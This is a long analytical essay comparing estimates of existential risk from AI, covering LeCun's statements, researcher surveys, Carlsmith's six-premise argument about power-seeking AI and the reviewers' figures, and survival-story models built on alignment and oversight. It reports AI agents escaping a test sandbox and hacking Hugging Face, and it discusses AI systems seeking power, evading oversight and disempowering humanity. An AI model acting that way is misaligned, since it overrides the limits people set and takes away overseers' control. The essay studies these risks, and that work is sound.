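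LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lists of p(doom) usually place him at or near the bottom, but sources give different figures for him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives less than 0.01%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post by LeCun as giving less than 1%. PauseAI describes his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid".

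The asteroid comparison is a much stronger claim than either percentage. Kent cites an estimate that the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. An estimate of 0.01% is a hundred times the chance per century, and the asteroid risk would take 10,000 years to reach it. Such an impact might also leave survivors, so the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is even lower.

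LeCun may never have meant so precise a claim. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a post about one of his online arguments, asked whether he was on record with any number below 0.1%. The commenter thought his view was that the problem looks manageable in various ways, so developers should proceed for now and reconsider if the outlook worsens. LeCun did call a "hard takeoff", in which AI very rapidly improves itself beyond human control, "utterly impossible", but that is only one route to catastrophe.

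In April 2026 LeCun wrote on X that any guess would be a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a far weaker claim than his earlier comparison with a giant asteroid. If somebody puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust at 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century, a risk one tenth as large would be about 1% per century, roughly 10,000 times the asteroid figure. Somebody with that 1% estimate could agree with the new statement. LeCun may still believe the lower number, since anything rarer than a giant asteroid is also much less likely than nuclear war, but the new statement doesn't commit him to it.

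If the argument behind an estimate has a 10% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 10% probability if it is, an estimate of one in a million rises about 10,000-fold, to about 1%. An estimate of 1% only roughly doubles, to 1.9%. LeCun's critics would therefore need to show which estimate he holds before accusing him of ignoring model uncertainty.

His other public remarks don't settle it. In 2023 he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, and described the idea of AI taking over as "a projection of human nature on machines". In May 2026 he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,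 seems to come closest to a number, but in the article the "zero concerns" are about recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about extinction, but a person can be entirely unworried about a risk of one in 10,000.

*Munk AI debate*, an essay by a critic, traces most of the disagreement to LeCun's belief that he knows, in broad outline, how to build human-level AI that stays subservient. The critic thinks the design would produce AI that pursues its own interests. If the design is the only argument for safety, the estimate depends on how likely it is to be flawed. With a 10% chance of catastrophe given a flaw, LeCun could hold an estimate of one in a million only if he put the chance of a flaw at no more than one in 100,000, which would be extraordinary confidence in a design for machines that don't exist.

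LeCun may have a second argument, if the commenter was right that he expects people to notice trouble and change course. If the design has a 10% chance of failing, attempts to repair the damage also have a 10% chance of failing, and catastrophe has a 10% chance of following when both fail, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. Someone who reasons this way can therefore reach a low estimate without claiming near-certainty about anything, though not one nearly as low as one in a million. Even the 0.1% figure assumes that the two failures are independent, and developers who misjudge how a system will behave may also be slow to notice their mistake.

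An incident in July 2026 bears on the second argument. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may be right about the cause, but engineers do make preventable mistakes, as they did when they lost the Mars Climate Orbiter. A preventable failure at a leading laboratory is some evidence that developers will make such mistakes with more capable systems.

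### What surveys of researchers add

Survey respondents all answer the same question, so their estimates are at least comparable. The largest survey with a usable question about extinction is the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at any time was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A version of the question with a 100-year limit produced the same median and a mean of 14.4%. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

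The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The middle 90% of answers to the version without a deadline ran from 0% to 70%, so about one respondent in 20 must have answered zero, and about one in 20 must have answered 70% or more. The correction would change the zeros most, but a respondent who answered zero may have rounded down from 0.1%.

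Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging hunches only produces another hunch. The survey's paper partly supports this complaint, warning that subject-matter experts "have been observed to perform poorly" at forecasting. The survey's results are also three years old, and Field notes that progress since a survey can make its answers out of date. These are good reasons to distrust the 5%, but they apply equally to an estimate of zero, so they don't show that the risk is negligible.

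Estimates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. More recently, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. In a chart that Scribner reproduces, the highest estimate is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, followed by 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and the lowest is 12.8%, for false information. These are several times the 5% median from 2023, even though they cover only five years, probably because catastrophic harm is a broader category than human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The estimates cannot be added to get a total, because a single disaster could involve both dangerous capabilities and a cyberattack.

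For his own survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale but were not asked for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and hears others say 20% could consistently hold both views.

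The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Someone who gives up one argument for safety will often still hold the rest of the cluster, so their fallback estimate stays low. In the same way, someone who gives up one argument for danger will often keep a high estimate. This explains why critics rarely change each other's estimates by finding a flaw in an argument. It doesn't justify either fallback, since the beliefs in a cluster may all depend on the same mistaken view of AI.

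Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the term. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, and there was no statistically clear difference between the texts. That counts against his explanation, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme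 that funded the study.

### How far the correction moves them

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 12 well-known people, and seven of them lie between 10% and 50%. If the chance of a flaw and the fallback estimate are both 10%, Bengio's 20% becomes 19%, and a 50% estimate from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, becomes 46%. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said 10%, which stays the same. Even with a 30% chance of a flaw, Bengio's estimate would fall only to 17%. Several people on the list gave ranges of 10 or 20 points, so the correction is often smaller than the uncertainty they already expressed.

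The correction matters much more for four of the 12 estimates because they are close to 0% or 100%. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0% and the 0.01% credited to LeCun both rise to about 1%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% falls to about 86.5% if we treat it as exactly 95%.

Yampolskiy's estimate varies by source. Field gives 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% and Scribner gives 99.99%. The first figure implies a 1% chance of survival, a hundred times the 0.01% implied by the last. After the correction for model uncertainty, the three figures give survival chances of 9.9%, 9.1% and 9.0%. For estimates this extreme, the exact figure matters much less than how likely his argument is to be wrong.

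Lists like this probably make extreme views look more common than they are, because people with striking estimates are more likely to be included. Three of the 12 people listed gave estimates above 80%, whereas only about one in 20 researchers in the 2023 survey gave 70% or more.

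## Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers' numbers

Most of the estimates on such lists come without working, so readers can't see where two people disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to give their own probabilities for the same premises, and the highest overall estimate was more than three million times the lowest.

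### Six steps to 5%

The route begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

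| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
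| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise mainly on his own forecast of AI progress. He had some doubt about the incentives to build planning agents because collections of specialised programs might do most tasks without them. On alignment, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He thought it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, since developers can train strongly against power-seeking, run tests and limit what the system can do. He expected smaller incidents to give warning before any trillion-dollar disaster, but he also expected careless developers to go ahead anyway and competition to push others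 to follow. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be very far from the loss of human control.

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of curiosity. He also tried to allow for his own bias, because specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, so his 5% is already partly an all-things-considered estimate.

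By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. In a reply to one of his reviewers, he said he was considering revising the fifth premise, because a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may already be close to losing control altogether. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the product to 10.3%.

The second premise has drawn criticism since companies began competing openly to build AI agents. It requires strong incentives to build systems with all three properties when they become feasible, and those incentives might be weak if some other design did the same work better. Some critics have read the 80% as the chance that anybody would try to build such systems, which is a weaker condition. Still, 80% looks low now, though raising it to 100% would increase the product only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

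### The same premises, twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for rough probabilities and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. The table gives the answers as percentages. Its last row shows the median answers of 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, who reviewed the premises in 2023. The final column shows each reviewer's overall estimate, which didn't have to equal the product of the premise probabilities.

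| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | <0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
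| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 1.7 | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Joseph Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
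| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | >77 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought systems of this kind were unlikely to exist by 2070, but would be very dangerous if they were built and proved hard to align. The engineer thought they would almost certainly be possible, but expected early warnings to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. Ten more years without such systems should therefore reassure Wallace, but would give the engineer little reason to change the estimate.

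### Thorstad's reasons

Thorstad's estimate is 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.00000022, or about 0.00002%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate comes from the premises on alignment (0.001) and disempowerment (0.005). If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, the result would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher.

According to the review, Carlsmith hadn't argued enough for instrumental convergence, here the idea that systems with different goals would all seek power. Thorstad (2026) gives the full objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Power would help most agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And an agent that does pursue power may want only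 a modest amount. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The fact that training is imperfect doesn't establish that claim. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives every living person tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad thinks this would require a system with a crude, hard-coded goal and little understanding of what people mean. When he put the scenario to the language model GPT-4o, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. Training does sometimes fail in practice. For example, an agent that was meant to open chests learned to hoard keys instead. But many of the examples involve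 very simple systems, and none comes close to the scale the claim requires.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that keeping options open tends to be the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards. In their model, an agent can either enter a room, where it can move between several states, or shut down, a single state it can never leave. If you shuffle any set of rewards among the states, the best reward usually lands somewhere other than shutdown, so most shuffles favour staying on.

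Thorstad replies that staying on isn't the same as disempowering anyone, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from one to the other. He also changes the model by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by the same theorem most agents would go there. If they would, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, we can't predict much about its behavior by counting its options. Shuffling also ignores where values come from. A shuffled version of someone who helps an old lady across the street might rob her, but that doesn't mean the helpful person was close to being a robber.

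The objection to counting options seems strong. The GPT-4o conversation is weaker evidence, because a system's answer to a moral question may not predict what it does when pursuing a task. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. But that incident was far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't undermine Thorstad's point about scale. Carlsmith has since accepted that the case for danger depends on more than instrumental convergence. It also depends on how well developers can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances, which he thinks his report should have made clearer.

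Showing that the leading arguments fail isn't enough to justify giving the alignment premise a probability of 0.1%. Thorstad's rule in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that bold claims start with tiny probabilities, helps to justify it. The 0.1% then depends on how implausible the claim that imperfect training would produce dangerous systems was to begin with, and several reviewers don't find that claim implausible at all.

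### One shared flaw or two separate ones

Suppose Thorstad's argument as a whole has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is Carlsmith's 5%. The corrected estimate is then 0.9 × 0.00002% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%.

Suppose that only the two smallest premises are in doubt. Each has its own 10% chance of resting on a flawed argument, in which case its probability becomes Carlsmith's 40%. The alignment premise then rises from 0.1% to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, which is 4.09%, and the disempowerment premise rises from 0.5% to 4.45%. Multiplying these by the other four gives about 0.008%, which is roughly 360 times Thorstad's figure but about a sixtieth of the earlier overall estimate of 0.5%.

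Most of this gap arises because two separate flaws have to occur together. If they are independent, the chance of both is only 1%, and that case contributes nearly 90% of the 0.008%. If a single mistake lay behind both premises, they would fail together 10% of the time, and the corrected estimate would be about 0.07%, nine times higher. The remaining sevenfold difference comes from Thorstad's other premises. Correcting only two premises leaves in place his 20% for incentives and his 30% for a trillion-dollar disaster, which correcting the whole argument discards.

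Thorstad's case probably falls between these extremes. A mistake about the goals of capable systems could undermine both of his small probabilities, but he may also have separate reasons to doubt permanent disempowerment, such as people's ability to fight back. He could also reject the 5% fallback, because it comes from the argument he disputes. With a fallback of 0.01%, correcting the whole argument would give only about 0.001%.

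He might also answer that 0.00002% already allows for error. With a 5% fallback, he could then put the chance that his argument is flawed at no more than about one in 230,000.

A shared flaw would also make the 0.5% for disempowerment too low, because that figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true, including the alignment premise, to which Thorstad gave 0.1%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single flaw lies behind both numbers, and that each premise has a 40% chance of being true if the flaw exists. If the flaw doesn't exist, Thorstad's numbers hold. Learning that the alignment premise is true would then raise the chance of the flaw from 10% to about 98%, and the probability of disempowerment should be about 39%.

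### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more general version of this complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He uses a shorter argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises. Its premises are that such systems become feasible by 2070, that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

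The third premise contributes most to the difference. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because a small improvement in a system's thinking can suddenly make it much more capable. A system that has worked out 90% of a design for lethal nanomachines, for example, can't do 90% of the damage. He therefore expects humanity to get few serious warnings and to waste any it does get, as he thinks it wasted the warning from the coronavirus, which cost $10 trillion. Carlsmith replied that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke an enormous backlash, and pointed to the reaction after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he doesn't expect one.

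About 15 points of his 23% chance of survival come from the possibility that such systems arrive after 2070. If they arrive by then, his numbers imply a 90% chance of catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's format produced much of his 5%. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability around 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6% and three multiply to 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between these. Someone who knew nothing about AI and chose all six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% would also get 1.6% on average.

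Soares also thinks that when people estimate the later steps, they don't fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. If the first few surprising steps have all come true, they probably have a common cause, such as general incompetence in governments and companies, which will make the remaining steps more likely too. Kokotajlo raised the same worry in his review. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the name "multiple stage fallacy" and makes the same criticism of a blogger who split the case for doom into five stages. The blogger had argued that even five stages at 90% each multiply to only 59%. The multiplication itself is not a fallacy, and 59% is correct if each of the 90% estimates is correct.

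Carlsmith knew of the problem, and his appendix also restates the premises as ways for things to go well, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this only reverses the bias, since humanity survives if any one premise fails. He wanted to see a case in which survival requires several things at once, such as at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without having all three, and a later model with four layers of protection relies on a similar idea.

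Lifland objected that Carlsmith's framing, which asks how a catastrophe could happen, leads people to consider whether one system or a few would take over. Lifland would instead ask how to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. The number of developers matters far more under this framing. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

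The best defence of decomposition is that some events require several things to happen. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of somebody winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone who judged that story as a whole could easily give it too high a probability. A good decomposition uses steps that the event requires, and if a common cause links them, it makes that cause a separate premise. Carlsmith thinks even the shortest case for catastrophe has about three such steps: powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Good forecasters also break questions down, partly because people tend to overestimate the probability of dramatic outcomes, such as a war following a border clash.

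The reviewers' answers provide some evidence of a downward bias. Garfinkel was surprised that his premises multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to 2%. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares guessed that using six premises would give him a lower number than using three, tried it, and got 69%. Some of these differences are legitimate, because an overall estimate can include catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. The differences are far too small to explain the range from 0.00002% to 77%. Two of Thorstad's six probabilities are below 1%, so his estimate doesn't come from multiplying cautious, middling probabilities.

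### The superforecasters in 2023

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the superforecasters' review with funding from Open Philanthropy. The participants first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their median probabilities for these multiply to 42%, while his probabilities multiply to 21%. But they thought that if those premises held, the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was only 25%, and that such a disaster would have only a 5% chance of leading to the disempowerment of humanity.

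Their medians multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. This gap fits the multiple-stage objection, though the product of the medians needn't equal the median of each person's product. Jenner, criticising a different estimate based on a survey that used a similar model, argues that surveys make the bias worse. One careful person may know about the problem and adjust for it, but a large group will include many people who don't.

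In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming somebody builds AGI by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that somebody will build it by then, so the two answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The later deadline may explain why this is higher than 1%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The written reviews mostly failed to persuade him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He was least inclined to defer to them on the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because that is largely a question of ethics. They gave this premise 40% and he gave it 95%, but using his number would raise the product of their estimates to only about 0.5%.

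### Disagreement and the chance of a flaw

The reviewers' estimates are too far apart to all be right. Suppose the evidence supports some best estimate, and a reviewer is roughly right if their answer is within a factor of three of it. Whatever the best estimate is, at most five of the 12 reviewers can be roughly right, because no range that wide contains more than five of their answers. At least seven are wrong, so a reader who picked a reviewer at random should put the chance of a serious error at 58% or more, far above the 10% in the corrections to Thorstad's figure.

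Some of the disagreement probably comes from reviewers reading the premises differently. The computer scientist who gave the sixth premise a probability far below 0.1% may have misread it, and one superforecaster gave different forecasts under two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. The reviews also arrived over about two years, during which AI improved a great deal.

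The 58% is an average, so it doesn't show who is wrong. One reviewer may have noticed something the others missed. Many of the higher estimates also rely on the same argument about power-seeking, so a single good objection could show that all of them are too high. Thorstad believes he has found one, and a reader who has checked it carefully may reasonably think it much less likely to be flawed than a randomly chosen review. It is harder to see how anyone could be confident enough to put the chance of a flaw as low as one in 230,000, when so many people who read the same report came to very different conclusions.

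Soares has the same problem, but he needs less confidence in his argument to sustain his estimate. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is 5% if it is, his 77% falls to about 70% and Thorstad's 0.00002% rises to 0.5%. Soares's estimate is then about 140 times Thorstad's instead of 3.5 million times, though they are still 69 percentage points apart.

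The reviewers' answers don't give a single fallback estimate either. Their median is about 2.8%, but a few very high estimates raise the mean to about 17%. With a 10% chance of a flaw, Thorstad's corrected estimate would be about 0.3% using the median and 1.7% using the mean.

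## Estimates built from ways humanity could survive

Each of Carlsmith's premises is a step toward catastrophe, so doubting any of them lowers the estimate. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead considers the ways humanity could survive and estimates the chance that all of them fail. This method can give 0.01% or 66%, depending on how likely a person thinks each one is to fail.

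### Four protections

The three philosophers begin with a two-step argument. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and they see four main ways for that to happen:

- **Technical plateau:** researchers never work out how to build systems powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans such systems and keeps to the ban.
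- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. They needn't be kind. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics would do.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI governs but people still run their own lives. The time frame is a few thousand years, far longer than Carlsmith's. Such a long period makes oversight especially hard. If AI had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of escaping control and destroying humanity, the chance over 3,000 years would be about 26%.

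Catastrophe requires all four protections to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If T, C, A and O mean that the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(¬T) × P(¬C|¬T) × P(¬A|¬T,¬C) × P(¬O|¬T,¬C,¬A)

The table shows the chance of success that five imaginary people give each protection, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and the resulting chance of catastrophe.

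| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Catastrophe** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Unlike Carlsmith's, this format makes catastrophe the default outcome, which is certain if every listed protection fails. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for exceptions.

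### Reasonable inputs, extreme results

People often say they are 90% sure of something, but being 90% sure of each of four protections gives a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The pessimist thinks each protection is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers the pessimist's chance of catastrophe is 9⁴, or 6,561, times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier. The optimist's chance of survival, 99.99%, is only about three times the pessimist's 34%.

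They accept that "seemingly reasonable disagreements" about single protections lead to large disagreements about the total risk. They still think the model supports a risk of at least 5%, and that the strong optimist's numbers are inappropriate, because every protection faces serious obstacles. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, a ban would need rival powers to cooperate, AI systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight depends on staff and switches that can fail. They point out that someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus protects humanity must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed, or the total risk will exceed 5%.

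Two protections that each have an even chance of working give a 75% chance that at least one works. If all four protections are equally likely to work, a 53% chance for each brings the chance of catastrophe down to 5%, and a 68% chance brings it down to 1%. A person can therefore reach an estimate of 1% without being very confident in any one protection.

The obstacles also have to be very serious to rule out the strong optimist's view. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. In their response to critics, they say that their point about AI seeking power need only lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points, since it is one consideration among several. But cutting the strong optimist's 90% for alignment to 85% raises the total risk only from 0.01% to 0.015%.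 Reaching 5% would mean taking nearly 40 points off each of the four protections.

### When protections fail together

A better objection to the strong optimist is that the 90% for oversight has to be its chance of working after the other three protections have failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the optimist's general view of AI is mistaken, and that if it is, each protection has only an even chance of working. The corrected estimate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 6.25%, or about 0.63%, which is 63 times the original 0.01%. Three failures would raise the chance that the optimist's view is mistaken from 10% to 93%, so oversight should get about 53% instead of 90%.

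Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai then checked seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, several might fail if developers won't accept the drawbacks of safety, such as weaker performance. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together.

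Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, works out what dependence could do to the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Grossi imagines someone who knows nothing about the four protections and so gives each an even chance. This person has overlooked that the best way to control powerful AI will probably involve other AI, which has to be aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each kind half of the 50%. If alignment has failed, the methods that need it are useless, so oversight has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

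0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is an increase of half, from 6.25% to about 9.4%.

A ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight, and it is unavailable if the cultural plateau has failed. Grossi now divides oversight into three equally likely kinds: methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban, and methods that need neither. Only the last kind can still work, which leaves a third of the 50%, or 16.7%. Oversight then fails 83.3% of the time:

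0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833 = 10.4%

Grossi is probably right that someone who ignores these connections will put the risk too low, but the size of the increase is arbitrary. It depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to favor any of them, and which Grossi admits is controversial. Someone who listed one kind of oversight that needs aligned AI and three that need neither alignment nor a ban would get 7.8% by the same steps. However oversight is divided, the total can't exceed 12.5%, the chance that the other three protections fail. And someone whose 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment and the ban had failed doesn't need to adjust it.

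Efforts to strengthen one protection can also weaken another. In Grossi's scenario, an accident leads to cuts in AI research, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods of control are out of date. Cappelen and colleagues describe nearly the reverse. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody sees a need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Whoever chooses the model's conditional probabilities can allow for such effects, but only if they have thought of them.

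### Missing protections and missing dangers

There may be more than four protections. Cappelen and colleagues say one could add a layer for "other survival stories", and Grossi tries it. An unknown protection with an even chance of working halves the moderate optimist's estimate, from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate protections, each with an even chance of working, the estimate falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give the unknown layer a probability, or even a range, and that the same is therefore true of the total estimate.

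Dividing the layer into four lowers the estimate only because giving each part an even chance raises the chance that at least one unknown protection works from 50% to about 94%. Someone who kept that chance at 50% would still get 3.1%, however many parts the layer had. But Grossi's main point holds, because a person who has no idea what the unknown protections are has little basis for choosing 5%, 50% or 94%.

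In a separate commentary, Dung suggests a protection that may have been left out. Many powerful AI systems might exist, none of them aligned with human goals, and each might prevent the others from taking over. Dung argues that estimates of the risk based on ways to survive tend to be too high because people overlook some of those ways, and that estimates based on ways to die tend to be too low for the same reason. Dung would therefore use the first kind of estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

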